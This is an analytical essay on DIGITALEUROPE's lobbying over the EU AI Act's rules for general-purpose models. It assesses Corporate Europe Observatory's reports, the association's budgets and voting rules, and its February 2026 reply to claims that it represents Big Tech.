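DIGITALEUROPE responded on the day of the deal with *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023). In it, Bonefeld-Dahl said that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had turned the use-based approach "on its head". She said companies would spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers, and she worried especially about small software companies with no experience of product legislation. The association also wrote that the Act, "if done right", could be "a positive force for AI uptake and innovation in Europe", and hoped that technical work in the following weeks would resolve the remaining issues.

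It repeated its cost estimate, now as "around €300,000", again without mentioning that it applied only to high-risk systems. Hacker cited a study by the non-profit The Future Society, which put compliance costs at roughly 1% of development costs for fairly advanced models. This is some evidence that developers could afford to comply with model rules. It has little bearing on the small software companies Bonefeld-Dahl was worried about, since most of them do not train such models.

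The phrase "last-minute attempt" is misleading. The Council's 2022 position already covered general-purpose AI, and in October DIGITALEUROPE itself had criticised the Parliament's June 2023 duties for foundation models. The final rules did take shape late, since Spain's draft with the numerical thresholds for systemic risk appeared only ten days before the deal. The Commission had not assessed the impact of these rules, so DIGITALEUROPE could fairly complain of haste. But the three governments' objections in November, which the association had supported, caused some of the delay.

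The claim that the deal turned the Act on its head is also exaggerated. The high-risk rules still depended on how companies used AI, and the deal added the model rules alongside them.

### Opposed readings of the deal

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. It called the deal "a major victory" for large technology companies, because negotiators had deleted most of the Parliament's binding obligations and left only transparency rules for most models. It added that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, was the only one above the computing threshold. Hacker thought Google's Gemini and one or two others might also exceed it.

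The two organisations compared the deal with different starting points. It went considerably further than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose AI, but dropped most of Article 28b's obligations for ordinary models. Corporate Europe Observatory's description is more accurate for these models, although the duty to have a copyright policy is more than a transparency rule. However, Corporate Europe Observatory gave too little weight to the upper tier. Developers of the most advanced models have to assess risks to fundamental rights if these amount to systemic risks, so the checks it described as deleted partly survived for those models.

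Statements by European developers also weaken DIGITALEUROPE's warning that regulation could put them out of business. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral AI, called the final Act "perfectly manageable" and that Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was "fine". But both had obtained concessions, so their satisfaction does not show that they could easily have complied with Article 28b.

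Bitkom (2023), another business group, criticised the deal more harshly than DIGITALEUROPE did, calling it a success for political show "at the expense of the economy and society". It complained that codes of practice would cover only a small part of the requirements. The adopted text is more flexible than Bitkom feared, since developers can use such codes to show compliance with the main obligations in both tiers.

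In *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), CCIA Europe objected to "stringent obligations" on developers of cutting-edge models. It warned that AI companies might leave Europe, but welcomed the chance for developers to show that a system was not high-risk. BusinessEurope (2023), a general employers' federation, called the deal "a positive step" and mainly criticised the rush and the legal uncertainty. DIGITALEUROPE was closer to Bitkom on the model rules, but shared BusinessEurope's hope that careful implementation could make the law work.

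Some in the industry were more positive. Jeannette Gorzala, vice president of the European AI Forum, said the provisions for smaller companies would strengthen European start-ups (Meyer, 2023, *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*).

### What DIGITALEUROPE has asked for since

The Act left much of the detail on model duties to a code of practice. In April 2025 several associations published an open letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, calling the code's third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient". They wanted fewer reporting obligations and more legal certainty for companies that modify existing models. DIGITALEUROPE is not among the 15 signatories on the version published by the Czech Confederation of Industry, but ten of them, including Bitkom, Numeum and Anitec-Assinform, had signed DIGITALEUROPE's November 2023 statement. The list may have grown,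 since Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* mentions only twelve associations.

In its June 2025 simplification package, DIGITALEUROPE proposed exempting general-purpose models already on the market from the model duties until their developers changed them significantly. It did not ask the EU to repeal the duties, but wanted the exemption because companies might otherwise withdraw older models that customers still used. The copyright duties would still apply to older models from August 2027. This was a notable change from 2023, when DIGITALEUROPE considered existing copyright law sufficient.

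It also wanted companies that adapt a model to count as model developers only if their changes were substantial and produced a new general-purpose model. A bank that adjusts a model for loan scoring would then avoid the developer's duties. This boundary is reasonable if the original developer still has to document the model the bank relies on.

The European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that it was an adequate way to comply with the Act. According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, known as the AI omnibus, mainly to deal with problems in implementing it and to reduce the burden on companies.

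By then the model rules were a minor target for DIGITALEUROPE. Its *AI omnibus* (2026), published in February, concentrated on postponing the high-risk rules and reducing overlaps with product legislation. It also asked for the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the model rules, to become an independent body, and for the Commission to lose its right to access source code when it evaluates a model. Independence could make enforcement more credible, since the same office now writes guidance and investigates companies. Without source-code access, investigators would have one less way to examine a model, though DIGITALEUROPE argued that documentation and audits were sufficient and that disclosure would create security risks.

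On 12 March 2026 DIGITALEUROPE and other associations published a joint statement on the omnibus. Agence Europe's *Europe’s digital industry calls for greater flexibility in revision of AI Act* counted 45 associations, while the list in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) has 48 names. The signatories asked for a separate, faster law to postpone the Act's deadlines, and wanted sector-specific laws to govern AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. They did not mention general-purpose models. They again cited the Commission's cost estimate, but this time wrote that it applied to a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system.

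The model duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the European Commission's published timetable, its enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, developers of newer models therefore face enforceable duties, whether or not they have signed the voluntary code. Developers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

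## What Corporate Europe Observatory reported and how DIGITALEUROPE replied

DIGITALEUROPE hardly appears in the three main pieces that Corporate Europe Observatory published on AI Act lobbying between February 2023 and March 2024. It is more prominent in the group's later work on technology lobbying in general. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE publicly objected that the group kept describing it as a representative of "Big Tech".

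### DIGITALEUROPE in the AI Act reports

Corporate Europe Observatory mentioned DIGITALEUROPE twice in its February 2023 report, *The lobbying ghost in the machine*. It quoted the association's December 2022 statement on responsibilities in the value chain, and it called the association "Big Tech-funded" when describing an event at which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had praised AI. The report also criticised large technology companies for lobbying through groups they belong to or sponsor, but its examples were BSA and Allied for Startups, not DIGITALEUROPE.

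The same report ranked organisations by their recorded meetings on AI with members of the European Parliament up to January 2023. Google led with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. DIGITALEUROPE was not in the top ten, so it had at most nine. Google, Microsoft and Siemens, which all won seats on DIGITALEUROPE's board that June, were in the top ten, so they evidently did not rely on the association to represent them.

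The text of Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, from November 2023, does not name DIGITALEUROPE. It reports that companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament had recorded in 2023, or 67%, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten meetings with Commissioners and their staff. These figures are good evidence that business had far more access than its critics, but they do not show how much of that access DIGITALEUROPE had.

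### How the group counted meetings

The data project Parltrack scraped the Parliament's meeting records for *Byte by byte* on 12 October 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory then picked out the meetings whose title or related subject mentioned AI, and used public information to categorise the lobbyists. This method would miss any meeting that covered the AI Act but was listed under "digital policy".

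The records were also incomplete. At the time of the first report, only members who negotiated a law for the Parliament or their political group had to report meetings, and some did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. Nobody in the far-right Identity and Democracy group had reported a meeting on AI. Assistants did not have to report meetings, although one told Corporate Europe Observatory that assistants do the drafting, so successful lobbyists prefer to meet them.

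The scrape took place four days before DIGITALEUROPE's October paper and six weeks before its joint statement, so the count of 277 meetings misses the weeks in which the association made its most detailed demands. The count mainly covers lobbying over the Parliament's own position, because 225 of the meetings took place before the Parliament's vote in June.

No comparable record exists for the Council. National diplomats do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists, and many governments keep no lobbying register. This is the most serious gap, because the opposition of France, Germany and Italy dominated the last weeks of the negotiations. DIGITALEUROPE's *Statutes & By-Laws* (2023) includes working with the member states "through our national trade associations" in the organisation's mission. Any meetings Bitkom held with German officials would be missing from these counts.

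DIGITALEUROPE told its members in a budget document, its *Memorandum* (2024), that closer collaboration with national associations had had "significant impact at the Member State level and on the Council". The example it gave was a November 2024 declaration on competitiveness, not the AI Act.

Even complete records would show only who met whom. The number of meetings doesn't establish how much influence a lobbyist had, because officials may reject an argument they have heard many times.

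### 86% or 78%?

*Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, a December 2023 statement by Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year. This is consistent with the figure in *Byte by byte*, 84 of 97 meetings (86.6%). In March 2024 the group gave the 2023 share as 78% and did not explain the difference.

The group may have added meetings from the end of the year. The share would have fallen to 78% with about 11 more meetings if none were with industry, or with 30 more if half were. The group may also have used a narrower category, since the March text refers to "corporate interests" and the earlier count to industry and trade associations. Reclassifying eight of the 84 meetings would have been enough to give 78%. The count of 84 out of 97 is safer to cite because its categories are clear, though industry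 had a large majority of the meetings on either figure.

### Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha

In its March 2024 article, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales" against strict rules for general-purpose AI. It relied on research by two other watchdogs, Observatoire des Multinationales in France and LobbyControl in Germany.

Mistral AI was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Just over two months later, its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission department in charge of the AI Act. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French Secretary of State for digital affairs with close ties to President Macron. As a minister in 2022, O had said "we need more regulation". French senators later criticised him for a conflict of interest.

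Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was also invited to a cabinet retreat that August, where he met the whole government. LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company argued that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the models. The German government adopted this position.

The evidence that the companies had access to governments is strong, but the evidence that this access changed policy is weaker because it rests mainly on timing and on the similarity between what the companies wanted and what the governments did. The most direct testimony comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of another French start-up, Dust, who attended a dinner with Macron. He wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next, though the remark,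 as quoted, does not mention the AI Act.

Microsoft, Google, Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE all wanted the law to focus on applications, so the similarity between their positions and the governments' does not show who persuaded whom. The governments also had their own reasons, such as the hope of building a national AI industry.

The article cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that many people involved had noticed large American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral AI was doing the "dirty work" for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral AI and a €15 million investment. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the start-up had acted as a front for Microsoft, but the article gives no evidence that it had. A simpler explanation is that a small French company could warn about Europe's competitiveness more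 credibly than Microsoft, and probably more credibly than DIGITALEUROPE, which had Google and Microsoft on its board.

### Lobbying budgets

An October 2025 analysis of lobbying budgets by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl names DIGITALEUROPE. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists it among the ten largest spenders in the digital sector, alongside Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung. Together the ten spent €49 million of the sector's €151 million a year. DIGITALEUROPE had raised its budget by €1.2 million in two years.

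The figures come from the EU Transparency Register, in which organisations declare their own annual spending, usually as a range. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow*, the two groups used the lower end of each range for the 2023 edition of the analysis, except in the lowest category, where they used the midpoint. The totals are therefore conservative if the declarations are honest. They cover lobbying on all digital policy and do not separate out spending on the AI Act.

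The 2023 edition put the sector's spending at €113 million, up from €97 million in 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* says this increase "coincided with" the proposal to regulate general-purpose AI. But most of the data were from 2022 and some were older, according to LobbyControl's *Lobbying power of Amazon, Google and Co. continues to grow*. Most of the increase therefore came before the Parliament's proposals of March 2023, although it overlapped with the Council's debate.

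Some of the later growth in spending reflects a longer list of organisations. The two groups counted 651 in 2023 and, according to TechCentral.ie (2025), 733 in 2025. Total spending rose by 34%, but average spending per organisation rose by only about 19%, from roughly €174,000 to €206,000. The Brussels Times reported that the number of lobbyists, in full-time equivalents, rose from 699 to 890.

### DIGITALEUROPE's resources

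The association's internal budgets give a better picture of its size. DIGITALEUROPE's *Strengthening our Project Capabilities* (2024) reports that project income of €1.165 million made up 17% of its revenue in 2023, which implies total revenue of just under €7 million. The later figures come from its 2024 memorandum and its *Memorandum* (2025).

| | 2024 forecast | 2025 forecast | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
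| Membership fees | €6.4 million | €6.8 million | €7.4 million |
| Total income | €8.3 million | €9.2 million | €10.1 million |
| Staff costs | €6.6 million | €7.4 million | €8.5 million |

DIGITALEUROPE's total reported income rose in 2025 partly because it began to report sponsorship before deducting costs. Its income figures are also larger than its spending on lobbying because its staff work on externally funded projects in areas such as digital skills and health. Still, the association was about to pass 50 permanent employees at the end of 2024, which gave it considerable capacity to follow a single law.

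DIGITALEUROPE had by then tied staff bonuses to members' ratings of its policy impact. In the 2025 memorandum, it listed delays to the high-risk rules and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law on compensation for harm caused by AI, among the industry's "key wins". Both an association asking members to approve a budget and a campaign group warning about lobbying have reason to exaggerate the lobby's influence, and their claims don't show that DIGITALEUROPE changed the outcome.

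### The association's reply

Bonefeld-Dahl did not dispute the spending figures when The Brussels Times reported them in October 2025. She said the association's growth "has been driven by the digitalisation of the European industries", and named manufacturing, defence, healthcare, finance, the automotive sector and the public sector. She added that European chief executives were very worried about complex and fragmented regulation.

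The list of new members largely supports her. According to DIGITALEUROPE, those that joined in 2025 included the tank maker KNDS, the hearing-aid maker Sonova, Renault, JPMorgan and American Express. Few of the 14 new members would fit any usual definition of "Big Tech", though the two financial companies are American.

DIGITALEUROPE gave a fuller reply on 23 February 2026. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which publishes allegations against companies and their responses, had invited it to answer two recent publications. One was an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) of the Commission's plans to amend the EU's digital laws, and the other was about social media. The reply therefore does not address the reports on the 2023 AI Act negotiations.

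DIGITALEUROPE (2026) rejected what it called a recurring claim that it represented "only or primarily" large technology companies. It said such companies were a small part of its membership of 43 national associations and 120 companies, which together represented more than 56,000 businesses in sectors from manufacturing and healthcare to energy and cybersecurity. It also said that members developed positions collectively under "a strict one member, one vote policy" and that all corporate members paid the same fee. It accused the reports of picking out a few companies and attributing positions to DIGITALEUROPE on that basis.

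DIGITALEUROPE also said that its work on the amendments mainly concerned simpler rules for industries such as machinery and health technology. It said its suggestions on data protection would clarify concepts such as anonymisation without removing core safeguards. It argued that existing laws already covered many of the practices that a planned Digital Fairness Act was meant to address, and that Corporate Europe Observatory had mistaken a call for restraint and coherence in regulation for an attack on human rights. The association added that it published its recommendations and followed the EU's transparency rules.

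### Whom does it represent?

The claim about membership is correct if "Big Tech" means Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. All five have been members, which would make them about 4% of 120 companies. The share is higher if the term includes other large technology companies, such as Nokia, Ericsson, SAP, Cisco and Dell. Those companies, Google and Microsoft held seven of the ten company seats on the board elected in 2023. The board was therefore weighted towards established technology companies, but not towards the five that critics usually mean.

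Most of the 56,000 businesses belong only to a national association and have no vote of their own in DIGITALEUROPE, so the figure is weaker evidence of representation than it seems.

US lobbying records contain a different description. The Maryland consultancy Vivid Strategies registered DIGITALEUROPE as a client from 27 January 2025 (*Lobbying Registration*, 2025). In its second-quarter report, filed on 14 July, Vivid Strategies (2025) declared $30,000 in income from this work and described the association as "representing leading US and EU technology companies". The same words appear in its *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on 10 October, and its *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on 21 January, a month before DIGITALEUROPE's reply.

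This is awkward for the association but weak evidence, because the consultancy wrote the phrase in a field about foreign interests in US policy, where it made sense to emphasise American members and technology. By July 2026 the association was filing from its own Brussels address, and DIGITALEUROPE's *Lobbying Report* (2026) leaves that field empty. It does list a US bill on transparency and documentation for AI models among the subjects the association lobbied on, but doesn't give the association's position.

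### What equal votes and fees settle

Equal membership fees limit how much financial influence any one company has. Judging by the 2026 budget, a full membership costs about €55,000, so the five largest American companies would together pay about €275,000, or 4% of membership income. "Big Tech-funded" is therefore true but misleading, since the other members together pay far more. Sponsorship added €732,000 before costs in 2025, and the budget does not list the sponsors.

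The voting rules are more complicated than the reply suggests. Under the version of the statutes that members adopted three days after the AI Act deal, companies and national associations form two blocs of equal weight. Each country has three votes, which its associations share equally. DIGITALEUROPE's website is more accurate than the reply because it applies "one member, one vote" only to companies. Decisions of the general assembly normally need two-thirds of the votes in both blocs, so neither large companies nor companies as a whole can impose a decision on the associations.

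Even with equal votes, some members can have more influence than others. A company can have influence in both blocs because, to join DIGITALEUROPE, it must also belong, or be about to belong, to a national association in a country where it has major operations. A multinational may belong to several of these associations and take part in their decisions. It can also assign more staff to follow a technical file than a smaller member can, and suggest wording before anyone votes.

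Most policy positions come from working groups, which try to reach agreement. If they cannot, a position can still pass unless members with more than a third of the votes cast keep opposing it. Members are supposed to hold out only when a highly important interest of their own is at stake. The one-third threshold prevents one company from blocking a position, but it also lets the association speak for members who disagree.

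Under the association's rules, if opposition exceeds a tenth of the votes, opponents can have their reservations noted in the published position with the Director General's approval. Below that level, the association may record the disagreement internally but does not publish it.

This matters for disputes like the one over Article 28b, where members had different interests. A bank and Google would each have had one vote on DIGITALEUROPE's position. But the published text would not show whether a few banks had objected, and broad support could have come from manufacturers who cared mainly about the high-risk rules. DIGITALEUROPE told its members that 66 of 138 respondents to its survey for 2026 gave top priority to implementing the AI Act. Interest in the law clearly extended well beyond the largest technology companies, but the survey does not show what the other members wanted from foundation-model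 developers.
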